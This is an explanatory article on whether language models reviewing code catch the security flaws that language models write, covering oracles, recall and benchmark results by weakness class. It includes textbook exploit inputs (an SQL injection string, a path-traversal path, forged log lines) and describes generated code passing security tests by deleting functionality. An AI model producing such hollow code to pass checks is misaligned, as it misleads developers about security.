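# Language-model vulnerability detection on code produced by language models

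## What happens when one language model writes code and a language model reviews it?

Many companies now use language models to write code and then to review it. A developer describes a feature in plain English, and a model called the *generator* writes the code. A model called the *reviewer* then checks the code for mistakes before it goes into the product. The reviewer may be a different model or a second copy of the same one. The generator and the reviewer may each be an agent, which is a model that can open files, edit them and run commands on its own. Part of the reviewer's job is to look for security flaws that would let an attacker steal data, take over a machine or act in someone else's name.

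Review by a language model helps only if it detects the generator's mistakes, which it may not. Models from different developers are probably trained on much of the same public code, and in some set-ups the generator and the reviewer are the same model with different instructions. It therefore matters whether language models miss the same kinds of flaw that they introduce.

### From a prompt to merged code

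Suppose the developer of a small online shop asks a coding agent for a page where customers can look up their invoices. The agent reads the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history, to see how the existing pages work. It writes the new page and runs the functional tests, which are small programs that use a feature as a customer would and check for the expected result. If a test fails, the agent edits the code and tries again. Once all the tests pass, it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. The diff is the set of lines that the change adds and removes. Merging the pull request makes the change part of the product.

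Automatic checks usually come before the merge. GitHub, a code-hosting site, sells a coding agent called Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the agent runs its new code through CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it). It also checks newly added libraries against a database of known vulnerabilities, looks for stray passwords and keys, and reviews the code for quality. The agent tries to fix any problems it finds before it finishes the pull request. A separate model review follows, in which the same product inspects the change it wrote. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot's code review now gives pull requests from Copilot's own agent a full review instead of falling back on a limited one.

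Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave reviewing agents the diff, the programmer's message describing the change and the whole repository, but no description of the flaw. The agent returned a list of findings, which could be empty. Each finding was supposed to name the place in the code, what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition it violates. Commercial reviewers add further steps. The system in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) sends several agents through a pull request in parallel, has them verify their findings to drop false alarms, ranks the rest by severity and posts comments, but leaves approval of the change to a person.

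The generator may avoid writing a security flaw, the static analyser may have a rule for it, the reviewer may report it, or the person who approves the change may spot it. But in August, Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding agents, examined 268 merged agent pull requests in significant public repositories and found that only 45.5% had a human reviewer. Once merged, a flaw stays live until a later scan, a bug report or an attack reveals it, and Yang and colleagues point out that a vulnerability missed in review can persist for years.

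Functional tests are missing from that list of safeguards because they rarely stop a security flaw.

### Two flaws that pass their tests

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a particular program that an attacker can exploit. A *weakness* is the type of mistake. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, gives each type a number. Researchers use these numbers as weakness classes, for example when they count how many programs contain CWE-89 (SQL injection).

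SQL is the language in which programs query databases. This function looks up a customer by name, and it builds the query by joining strings:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

A functional test calls the function with the name Alice, gets Alice's record back and passes. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field instead. The condition in the query becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, and the database returns the whole customer table. The repair is small: send the query with a placeholder and pass the name separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command. (A test with a customer called O'Brien would have made the query fail, because the apostrophe ends the string early. But someone has to think of O'Brien.)

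This is a *data-flow flaw*. Untrusted input, `name`, travels to a dangerous operation, `db.execute`, and a reader can follow it there line by line.

The second example is the shop's invoice page:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(number):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(number)
    return jsonify(invoice.to_dict())
```

A functional test logs in as Alice, requests her invoice, number 1041, checks the total and passes. But Alice can change 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and read Bob's invoice, because the code checks only that the visitor has logged in, not who owns the invoice. Two more lines would fix this by comparing the invoice's owner with the current user and refusing the request if they differ.

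The catalogue also lists this flaw, in MITRE's *CWE-639*, as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". GCVE's *CWE 639* adds that the attacker would probably have to be an authenticated user, so the login requirement above offers little protection. CodePath's *Insecure Direct Object Reference*, a teaching guide that also uses an invoice as its example, places the flaw under Broken Access Control, the highest-ranked category in the 2025 list of web risks from the security non-profit OWASP. It also files CWE-639 under a broader class, CWE-284. This nesting makes studies harder to compare, since two research teams can count the same missing line under different numbers.

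The invoice page has a *missing-check flaw*, meaning that the code lacks a check it needs. Untrusted input reaches the database here too, but it also does so in the correct version, and no single line is wrong. The same function would have no flaw if it displayed products from a public catalogue instead of invoices. To identify the flaw, a reviewer has to know, or work out from the rest of the repository, that invoices are private.

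Fixed rules have trouble with such code for the same reason. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security* makes this point about static analysis in general, which matches code against known patterns and so catches exposed passwords and outdated encryption but often misses broken access control. Anthropic sells an alternative, so its claim calls for some caution, but the invoice page example supports it. Whether a language model does better on such code has to be measured.

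Researchers judge separately whether a program works and whether it is safe. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a functionality oracle returns 1 if a program does what the task describes, and a security oracle returns 0 if the program has a vulnerability of a given class. A program counts as a success only if both oracles return 1, with the security oracle doing so for every class that applies. In this literature, an *oracle* is any procedure that decides whether a program really is vulnerable. It may be an exploit test, a proof, a static analyser or an expert, and these differ in what they can detect. With an oracle that tried the two attacks above, both functions would score 1 for functionality and 0 for security.

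### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a generator writes 100 programs, the oracle finds exactly one flaw in each of 20 of them, and a reviewer then reads all 100.

| | Reviewer reports the flaw, or a flaw that is not there | Reviewer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program has a flaw | 15 found | 5 missed | 20 |
| Program has no flaw | 8 false alarms | 72 | 80 |

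*Recall* is the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds. Here it finds 15 of 20, so recall is 75% and the *miss rate*, the share it misses, is 25%. The reviewer also raises eight *false alarms*, which are reports of flaws that do not exist. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct, here 15 of 23, or 65%.

An average recall of 75% can hide large differences between types of flaw. Suppose 12 of the 20 flaws are injections and 8 are missing ownership checks, and the reviewer finds all 12 injections but only 3 of the missing checks. Overall recall is still 75%, but recall on missing checks is 37.5%. A shop worried about its invoices should care about the recall on missing checks.

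Evaluations must define what counts as finding a flaw. Yang and colleagues give credit only when a finding explains the root cause, so a warning that points to the right line for the wrong reason is a miss. By that standard, the best of their eight models found 207 of 265 known vulnerabilities, a recall of 78.1%, and the weakest found 32.5%. They caution that a finding matching no known flaw is not necessarily a false alarm, since a change may contain unlisted vulnerabilities.

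Requiring more reviewers to agree on a finding can reduce false alarms, but it can also lower recall. GitHub's engineers give an example in a post from 30 November 2026, which Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduce. Three reviewers read a change to a product catalogue. One warns that a missing product will crash the page, which is a false alarm because a file outside the change already handles missing products. The other two findings are real bugs, one reported by all three reviewers and the other by two. If GitHub publishes every finding, recall is 100% but one comment in three is wrong. If it publishes only findings that at least two reviewers report, it leaves out the false alarm and keeps both bugs. If it requires all three to agree, it also leaves out the bug that only two reported, and recall falls to 50%.

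Reducing false alarms can mean missing more flaws, which matters when reading vendors' figures because many of them measure only false alarms. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, from March 2026, reports that the false positive rate of its security agent fell by more than 50%. Neither figure measures how many flaws the reviewer missed, and a reviewer that reports few findings can do well on both.

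GitHub reports recall of 57% to 67% for the three tiers of Copilot's code review, counting all bugs and not only security flaws. It estimates these figures by comparing Copilot's comments with the issues that other agents or humans identified in the same pull requests, so a bug that everyone misses is not counted. If models share blind spots, this method will tend to overstate their recall.

### How common the arrangement is

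JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, of whom 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (April 2026). Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

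The figures for public code are lower. A December edition of the same index from Amplifying (2026) found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub. *Agentic Much* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by late February. These figures measure different things (developers, lines, pull requests, projects), and the public counts miss agents that leave no trace.

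Language models are also reviewing more code. By March 2026, Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Anthropic runs its own reviewer on nearly every pull request in the company because, it says, code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and human review had become the bottleneck.

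All three companies also offer tools specifically for security:

- OpenAI's agent scans repositories commit by commit, as OpenAI's *Codex Security* explains. (A commit is one saved change.) In the 30 days before its March launch it went through more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical findings.
- Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a scanner that re-examines each of its findings and proposes patches for a person to approve. A simpler command, from Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, checks for SQL injection and for authorization flaws, among other things.
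- GitHub has a similar command. GitHub's *Dedicated security review command now available in Copilot CLI* (2026) lists injection and broken access control among its 11 categories. For the version in the Copilot app, GitHub (2026) names injection and four other examples, and access control is not one of them.

So the vendors know about both kinds of flaw in the examples above. But naming a class of flaw in a prompt or on a product page takes little effort, and we can infer little from it about recall on that class.

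### Three claims that sound alike

"Models miss the flaws they write" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

It can mean that a model is especially likely to overlook flaws in its own code. On this reading, if Claude wrote the invoice page, it would be less likely to report the missing check than an equally capable model would be, and less likely than it would be if someone else had written the code. The comparison is needed because a model that misses half of its own flaws and half of everyone else's is a mediocre reviewer, but it is no worse at reviewing its own code.

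Language models from different developers can share blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 flaws. If their misses were unrelated, about 9 flaws would get past both. If 25 do, the second reviewer adds very little, even if it comes from a different developer. GitHub's engineers argue for mixing models because models have "specific blind spots", but a model can also have blind spots in common with its competitors.

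Or it can mean that the *weakness classes* coincide, so that the types of mistake most common in generated code are also the ones reviewers most often miss. This is a claim about averages, and it could be true even if no model were any worse at reading its own code. Perhaps checks are easy to leave out and their absence is hard to notice for anybody, people included. The overlap would still raise the escape rate, the share of generated programs that contain a flaw the reviewer misses (5 in 100 in the table).

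The remedies differ as well. If models overlook flaws in their own code, the shop should have a different model review the invoice page. If all models miss the same flaws, paying for a second model adds little. If models miss particular classes of flaws, the shop should test for those classes directly, for instance by logging in as Alice and requesting Bob's invoice.

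## How do researchers decide that generated code is vulnerable?

Logging in as Alice and requesting Bob's invoice shows whether that one page is vulnerable, but the test requires a running shop, two accounts and someone who thought of the attack. Few studies can do this for thousands of generated programs, so most have used methods that take less work. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) surveyed papers from leading software engineering venues in 2025 and found that research on generated code relied heavily on static analysers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, likewise finds that most benchmarks still use static checks on single functions, one weakness class at a time.

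All introduction rates and miss rates are based only on the flaws that an oracle detects. A program whose flaws the oracle misses is counted as safe.

### Static analysers

A static analyser checks source code against a set of rules and returns a list of warnings, each usually with a line number and a CWE number. Some rules match risky calls, while others trace data through the program. For example, a rule for SQL injection could trace `name` in the customer search to `db.execute`. Many studies count a program as secure if the analyser returns no warnings.

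Programmers can write the same mistake in many ways, and a rule describes only some of them. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that has to check a web address from a user before redirecting there. CodeQL's rule for this looks for a few unsafe checks, such as testing only how the address starts or ends. The rule caught two unsafe programs but missed two others that differed only slightly, and it flagged a safe program.

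Missing checks, such as the one on the invoice page, are even harder to detect with fixed rules, and an analyser often gives no warning about them.

### Expert inspection

An expert reads the code and the task description, usually with a particular weakness class in mind, and labels the program secure or vulnerable. The result can differ greatly from a static analyser's. The team behind SecurityEval, an early benchmark, used CodeQL on code from GitHub Copilot and found the expected weakness in 18.46% of samples. By hand, they found it in 73.84%, as de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) report in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*

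Firouzi and Ghafari made this comparison on a larger scale. They took 108 Python tasks, each designed to test for one class from the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered every task ten times, criticising and revising its own code as it went, which gave 1,080 programs. One reviewer read all of them and a second independently read 108, one per task. A faculty expert settled any disagreements that discussion did not. The reviewers' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. (Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect.)

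By these labels, 61% of the programs were secure. The static analyser Semgrep rated 60% secure, and CodeQL rated 80% secure. Semgrep's overall figure was close to the labels' figure, but program by program, only 65% of its reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the labels.

The totals can match because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a tool might check 100 programs, of which 61 are secure and 39 are vulnerable. If it passes 17 of the vulnerable programs and flags 18 of the secure ones, it rates 61 − 18 + 17 = 60 programs secure. This is only one fewer than the true number, although the tool is wrong about 35 programs.

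Even 65% is only four percentage points higher than the share of labels a tool would match by never reporting anything, because 61% of the programs are secure.

The paper's figures are not fully consistent. Its recall and precision figures, combined with the shares rated secure, imply agreement with the reviewers of about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which would reverse the tools' order. On either set of figures, the tools are poor substitutes for the reviewers, because Semgrep's recall was 54% and CodeQL's was 34%.

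One program that both tools passed was supposed to redirect visitors only to example.com, but its check could let through an address beginning `example.com@evil.com`. A browser reads that as a user name followed by the real destination, evil.com. GPT-4o often proposed this code as secure. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found the problem and fixed it.

Expert review can also miss flaws, sometimes by design. The reviewers here looked only for the vulnerability class that each task targeted, so a program they labelled secure may contain a different flaw. Nobody checked whether the tools' warnings about other classes were correct. Because reviewing is slow, the second reviewer saw only a tenth of the code.

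### Formal solvers

A formal solver checks whether a program has a precisely stated property, such as never reading outside an array. Software translates the program and the property into logic, and the solver searches for an input that breaks the property. It may find one, prove that none exists (often only up to a limit, such as a number of loop repetitions), or run out of time. Suppose a C program lets the user choose `i` and then reads `prices[i]` from an array of ten prices. The solver could return `i = 10` as a counterexample, because C numbers the ten entries from 0 to 9.

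De Moura and colleagues report that Tihanyi and colleagues applied formal verification to 331,000 C programs generated by nine models and found at least 62.07% of them vulnerable. The method suits memory and arithmetic errors because these are defined the same way for every C program. A counterexample is strong evidence that the error is real, but not always that an attacker could supply the input that triggers it in practice.

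A solver can detect violations only of rules that someone has stated. Bob's invoice is private because of how the shop works, so someone would have to write that rule as a property before a solver could check it.

### Exploit tests

An exploit test attacks the running program and checks whether the attack had its intended effect, so it requires working code and a prepared attack. *SoK* treats the result of an exploit test as a property of the code, but a static label as a property of the checker.

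CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 small tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 weakness classes. The model receives a description of a function and its inputs and outputs, with no hint that security matters. Each task has functional tests, which compare the function's output with the expected answer, and security tests, which can also monitor running time, memory access and changes to data. The team checked these tests against their own solutions. Safe solutions had to pass both sets, and unsafe ones had to pass the functional tests but fail at least one security test. This confirms that a working answer can be vulnerable and that the flaw is avoidable.

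*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests entire web backends, the parts of applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 scenarios with each of 14 programming frameworks. In one scenario, the model must build a calculator that receives an expression as text and returns the result. The easy solution in Python is to pass the text to `eval`, which runs it as code. Given `1 + 2*3`, the program correctly returns 7. The exploit sends a system command instead. If the reply shows that the command ran, the program is vulnerable.

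Exploit tests can catch flaws caused by missing checks because they test what the program does rather than how its code looks. BaxBench's 13 weakness classes include two for access control.

#### Why security tests need functional tests

A program that does nothing can pass security tests because, for example, it never returns another user's invoice. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that an attempt that implements nothing passes all their security tests, so their main score counts a task only if the code also passes the functional tests.

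Generated code can pass a security test because the vulnerable part is missing, even if the program no longer works. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, examined methods meant to make models write safer code. In one case, a model had written a working program with unsafe file handling. With the CodeGuard+ method, it produced some import statements and an empty function, which would pass every security test. Another method, PromSec, revises the prompt until a scanner finds nothing wrong. The researchers inspected 63 programs that worked but were insecure before PromSec, and were secure but broken afterwards. In 92% of them, the vulnerable code was gone.

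A program that refuses every request is a less obvious version of the same problem. An invoice page that did this would pass the security test by blocking the attack on Bob's invoice, but it would also stop Alice from seeing her own. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried a deny-all program on each of their 145 tasks to check that the functional tests rejected it, and they had to strengthen the tests for six.

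Some security tests inspect a program's source text instead of attacking the program as it runs. Wu and colleagues found many such tests in an existing collection that supplied many of their tasks, and a solution could sometimes pass them by adding the right comment. Their experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required this code to fail them.

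#### Attacks that nobody wrote

Even good exploit tests can prove only that a program is vulnerable, not that it is safe, because they cover only the attacks their designers thought of. Vero and colleagues therefore describe their score as an upper bound on security. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) suggests that expert-written exploits do miss vulnerabilities. Its automatically generated exploits flagged more of the same BaxBench solutions as insecure than the expert-written ones did, and a manual audit found only one unsound exploit among 71.

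*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that a test may also reject a safe program because the program's behavior differs from what the test was written to accept.

### Language models as judges

A model judge takes the code, usually with instructions about what to look for, and outputs a verdict. It doesn't need hand-written rules or a running program, and it could in principle detect a missing ownership check. The vulnerabilities it misses are harder to list than those a static analyser misses, because it has no set of rules to inspect.

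Dai and colleagues compared two model judges with three static analysers on a small set of programs that they also checked by hand. Their results cover 21 vulnerable programs and 21 secure ones:

| Oracle | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (model) | 21 | 21 |

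Llama flagged every program as vulnerable, so its perfect recall doesn't show that it can tell vulnerable code from safe code. Qwen did little better. For example, it flagged one program for leaking secrets into a log, although the program kept no log.

Those results come from old models and a tiny sample, and other evidence is more favourable. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a model judge beat static tools by a wide margin on 142 generated Python programs with human labels. Checking a judge against people is good practice, and *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) also compares its security judge with two human annotators.

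#### The circularity problem

A judge that is accurate on average can still be the wrong oracle for deciding whether models miss the flaws they write. Suppose models write 100 programs, of which 20 contain an injection and another 20 lack an ownership check. A model judge finds 18 of the injections but only 5 of the missing checks. The study then reports introduction rates of 18% and 5%, which makes missing checks look rare even though both flaws occur in 20% of the programs.

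Other researchers then use these labels to test a reviewer that misses the same flaws as the judge. The reviewer finds all 5 of the labelled missing checks, so its recall on that class appears to be 100%. Its true recall is 25%, because the labels omit the other 15 missing checks, which are the ones that models both write and fail to detect.

Using a judge from a different developer helps only if it has different blind spots, which researchers are still investigating. Human labels avoid the problem as long as people do more than confirm or reject a model's reports. Exploit tests largely avoid it too, even when a model helps to write them, because running the program decides the result. Wu and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max to help write their tests, but required each security test to fail on code with a known vulnerability and pass on the repaired version. Tests written with a model's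 help could still omit an attack.

#### Nine scripts and a limit of five

A study's vulnerability counts can depend heavily on a model reviewer, as in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026). Kahn and Hastings asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three Python scripts each: one to collect product data from websites, one to send emails and one to sort files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reviewed the nine scripts, reported 45 vulnerabilities and merged the duplicates, leaving 17 kinds. Nine of these appeared in code from all three models and 14 in code from at least two.

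The paper concludes that the risk comes from the type of task and not from any particular model. That may be true, but the review prompt told Claude Code to list at most five problems per script. All nine scripts reached that limit, which gave 45 findings, so the total is a poor measure of how many flaws the scripts contained. The limit also helps to explain why the three models had such similar results, with 12 to 14 kinds of vulnerability each, since none could have received more than 15 findings.

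The overlap between the models may also partly reflect what Claude Code tends to report, since it reviewed all nine scripts with the same prompt. Some of the findings, such as code that never runs, are barely vulnerabilities. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand or tried to exploit them.

Kahn and Hastings acknowledge that such a review is no substitute for formal static analysis or manual review by experts. They chose it because an office worker who generates a script with a model would probably use a model to check it too. The study represents that situation reasonably well, but it cannot establish which flaws the three models introduce or how often.

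### Lists of flaws that models "tend to introduce"

The choice of oracle can change which weakness class appears most common. Dai and colleagues ran three static analysers on the same set of programs from one model. CodeQL rated 99% of them secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. Bearer's most common finding was CWE-327, broken or risky cryptography, with 200 reports. Researchers using only Bearer would rank weak cryptography first, while those using only CodeQL might conclude that the model's code had hardly any security problems.

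The choice of tasks also affects which flaws a benchmark finds. A benchmark cannot find a class of vulnerability that none of its tasks could provoke, and a class with many tasks will produce many flaws. Of Yu and colleagues' 145 tasks, 65 concern memory safety and 42 concern injection. They built the tasks from publicly reported vulnerabilities that they could reproduce, so the mix partly reflects which vulnerabilities people had already found and could demonstrate. Raw counts from such a benchmark would be a poor measure of how common each class is in everyday generated code. The share of tasks in each class that a model gets wrong is more informative, but it can be based on very few tasks. In CWEval, several classes have only one or two tasks, and de Moura and colleagues treat their results for individual classes as observations about those tasks.

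A successful exploit is good evidence that a model can introduce a given flaw. A low count is much weaker evidence that the model rarely introduces it, especially when the flaw is a missing check. Static analysers often cannot detect missing checks, and exploit tests find them only if someone wrote the right attack. If a list based on static analysis has SQL injection near the top and omits CWE-639, the class of the invoice flaw, the models may have written the ownership checks correctly, or the analyser may have been unable to detect missing ones.

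## Which weaknesses do language models put into code?

GitHub opened Copilot to its first users in 2021 and to everyone in June 2022, and security researchers soon tested it. Pearce and colleagues wrote scenarios based on the weaknesses in MITRE's Top 25 and had Copilot complete them in C and Python. About 40% of the results contained a vulnerability, according to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026). De Moura and colleagues cite another early test in which only 5 of 21 programs from ChatGPT were secure without further prompting.

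The 40% comes from scenarios designed to elicit flaws, so it is not a rate for everyday code. Another team later rewrote the scenarios as plain-English prompts, one of which asks for a function that takes `name` from a web address and opens the file `images/name`. Morkonda and colleagues gave this prompt to seven tools. Google's Gemini wrote what the prompt described, so a visitor who requests `../../etc/passwd` gets a system file that lists the server's user accounts. IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks access to files outside the folder. Code that does only what such a prompt describes is vulnerable, so these prompts measure how often a model adds protection without being asked.

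The prompts can also determine how serious the flaws look. Morkonda and colleagues rate severity by vulnerability class, and 75 of their 81 prompts target a class rated critical or high. Their finding that most of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity was therefore to be expected. Their paper appeared in 2026, but the models they tested include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024.

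Early research did not settle whether people write more secure code than language models. Among the studies that Morkonda and colleagues review, one found that models and human programmers wrote about equally secure code. In another, programmers with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and a third found no significant difference.

### Thirty-two models on the same tasks

The most detailed recent results come from an October 2026 study by de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, who ran 32 models on CWEval. This benchmark has 119 small tasks covering 31 weakness classes, and it both tests whether each program works and attacks it. The models come from seven families: Google, OpenAI, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The study includes three successive releases of each family's main model, or flagship, and smaller, cheaper models from some families.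 OpenAI's flagships, for example, are GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026).

Every model attempted every task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The prompts did not mention security. The researchers left out Claude and Llama because Cannavale and colleagues had already tested those families on the same benchmark.

The *functionality-security gap* is the share of all programs that work but do not withstand the attack. If 90 of the 100 programs for each task work and 63 of those also withstand it, the gap is 27 percentage points.

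The *conditional vulnerability rate*, (*p* − *b*)/*p*, leaves out the broken programs. In this example it is 27/90, or 30%. De Moura and colleagues use it to compare weakness classes.

They also calculate what happens if a developer asks up to 50 times. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts works and is secure is

```
1 − C(100 − b, k) / C(100, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Replacing *b* with *p* gives the chance that at least one attempt works, and the gap for *k* attempts is again the difference between the two. Suppose only 2 of 100 programs are secure. A single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, but 50 attempts include a secure program about 75% of the time. The single-attempt gap is closer to what developers experience, since they usually accept the first answer. The gap at 50 attempts is a better guide to whether a model can write a secure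 solution at all.

With one attempt, the gap for each family's newest flagship ranges from 13 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table gives the change in percentage points since the first flagship tested in each family. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Family | Middle flagship | Newest flagship |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | −1.1* | −9.4 |
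| MiniMax | +1.0* | −5.6 |
| Qwen | +0.5* | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | −1.4* | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | +0.5* | −3.7 |
| Google | −6.5 | −2.7* |

The rows are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's three flagships span 26 months and MiniMax's span less than six. OpenAI's gap seems to have widened by about three points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers tested each model only against the first in its family, so they did not test this change directly.

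Google's models improved more than the change in the gap suggests, because a model that writes more working programs has more chances to write insecure ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a working program 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 94% of the time, while the gap, which counts all programs that work but are insecure, fell from about 31 points to 28. The insecure share of working programs therefore fell from roughly 45% to 30%.

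The gap did not differ significantly between the cheaper model and the flagship in 13 of 22 comparisons. In eight of the other nine, the cheaper model did worse, with a wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose single-attempt gap was about five points narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which classes persist and which come back

The averages hide large differences between weakness classes. This table summarises results that de Moura and colleagues highlight, all for working programs.

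| Class | The mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log injection (CWE-117) | A user's line breaks reach a log | Near the maximum in almost every model |
| HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) | A user's line breaks reach a header of a web server's reply | Near the maximum, except at OpenAI |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | A user's text reaches a web page unescaped | Zero for OpenAI's newest flagship, much lower at Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, at the maximum for Qwen, worse than before at Moonshot |
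| XPath injection (CWE-643) | A user's text changes a query on an XML document | Solved at OpenAI and nearly solved at Moonshot and Z.ai, but most programs from DeepSeek and Google's flagship are insecure |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A user's input selects a file outside the intended folder | At least half insecure in every newest model except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Signature verification (CWE-347) | The program accepts data without properly checking its signature | Better at Google and OpenAI, with no comparable gain elsewhere |
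| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | A user's input sends the server to an unintended address | Better in every family |
| Resource consumption (CWE-400) | A user's input can exhaust the computer | Worse in the flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | The program reads past the end of a block of memory | Zero in GPT-4o, higher in OpenAI's newest models |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | A number grows too large for its storage | Almost zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of any newest model |

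Log injection is less famous than SQL injection. A program usually writes one line to its log for each event, and the typical Python answer in this study builds that line as follows:

```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If an attacker sends a message that contains a line break followed by `[09:00] Received: payment confirmed`, the log shows two events, one of which never happened. Removing line breaks from `msg` would prevent this. HTTP response splitting results from the same failure to remove line breaks, but in the headers of a web server's reply. Line breaks separate these headers, so an attacker who can put one into a header's value can add headers or even change the page. The models' code often checked the header's data type with some care but left the line breaks in.

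De Moura and colleagues call these two classes a blind spot shared by the field. Cannavale and colleagues also found both near the maximum for GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. Lack of ability seems an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs in the header class, though GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. A function that logs a message without handling line breaks lets forged entries through if the logging library doesn't handle them either, although one could argue that this is the library's job. The researchers tested only how models write code, not how they review it, so it is unknown whether the same models would notice the missing step in someone else's program.

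The regression on resource consumption comes from a search task. Older models solved it with a plain text search, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the user's search term as a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. This lets the newer programs do more, but it also makes them vulnerable, because some regular expressions take an extremely long time on certain texts and the attacker supplies both here.

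The same class of weakness can also be common in one language and rare in another. Among working programs in the signature class, 73% were insecure in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. The insecure programs check the signature with the right key but let the sender choose which of several algorithms to use. Python's library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before it will read a signed token, so almost every Python program names one.

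When loading YAML, a format for configuration files, 80% of working Python programs had CWE-502, a weakness that can let a malicious file run code. None of the JavaScript programs had it, and JavaScript's loader is safe by default. The Python prompt already imported an unsafe loader, and most of the programs used it. Coding agents can similarly copy flaws from the code around them.

C had the highest overall vulnerability rate for 27 of the 32 models. To prevent cross-site scripting in C, the model has to write its own escaping function, whereas Python and Go need only a single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate for this flaw was close to zero in Python and Go, but every working C program it wrote for this class of weakness was insecure. These results fit De Moura and colleagues' conclusion that models follow the shortest path the language or prompt offers.

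Some weakness classes were tested with only one or two tasks, so a model that appears to fail at XPath injection may be failing at one particular function. The benchmark is also older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. That could inflate the improvements, but it would not explain why the failure rate for log injection stayed near the maximum.

None of the weakness classes that the researchers single out concerns which customer may see which record, which is a more serious limitation for readers interested in access control. The closest is signature verification, where the insecure programs don't restrict the algorithm. Most of the others are data-flow flaws or errors in memory and arithmetic.

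### Why headline rates differ so much

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, regularly publishes tests of generated code. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that roughly 44% of tasks in July ended in code with a known vulnerability. The October figure was 38%, according to Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026). SPLASH, another 2026 study, found that only 6% to 8% of working programs from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure. These results don't contradict each other, because Veracode's figures are percentages of tasks and SPLASH's are percentages of working programs.

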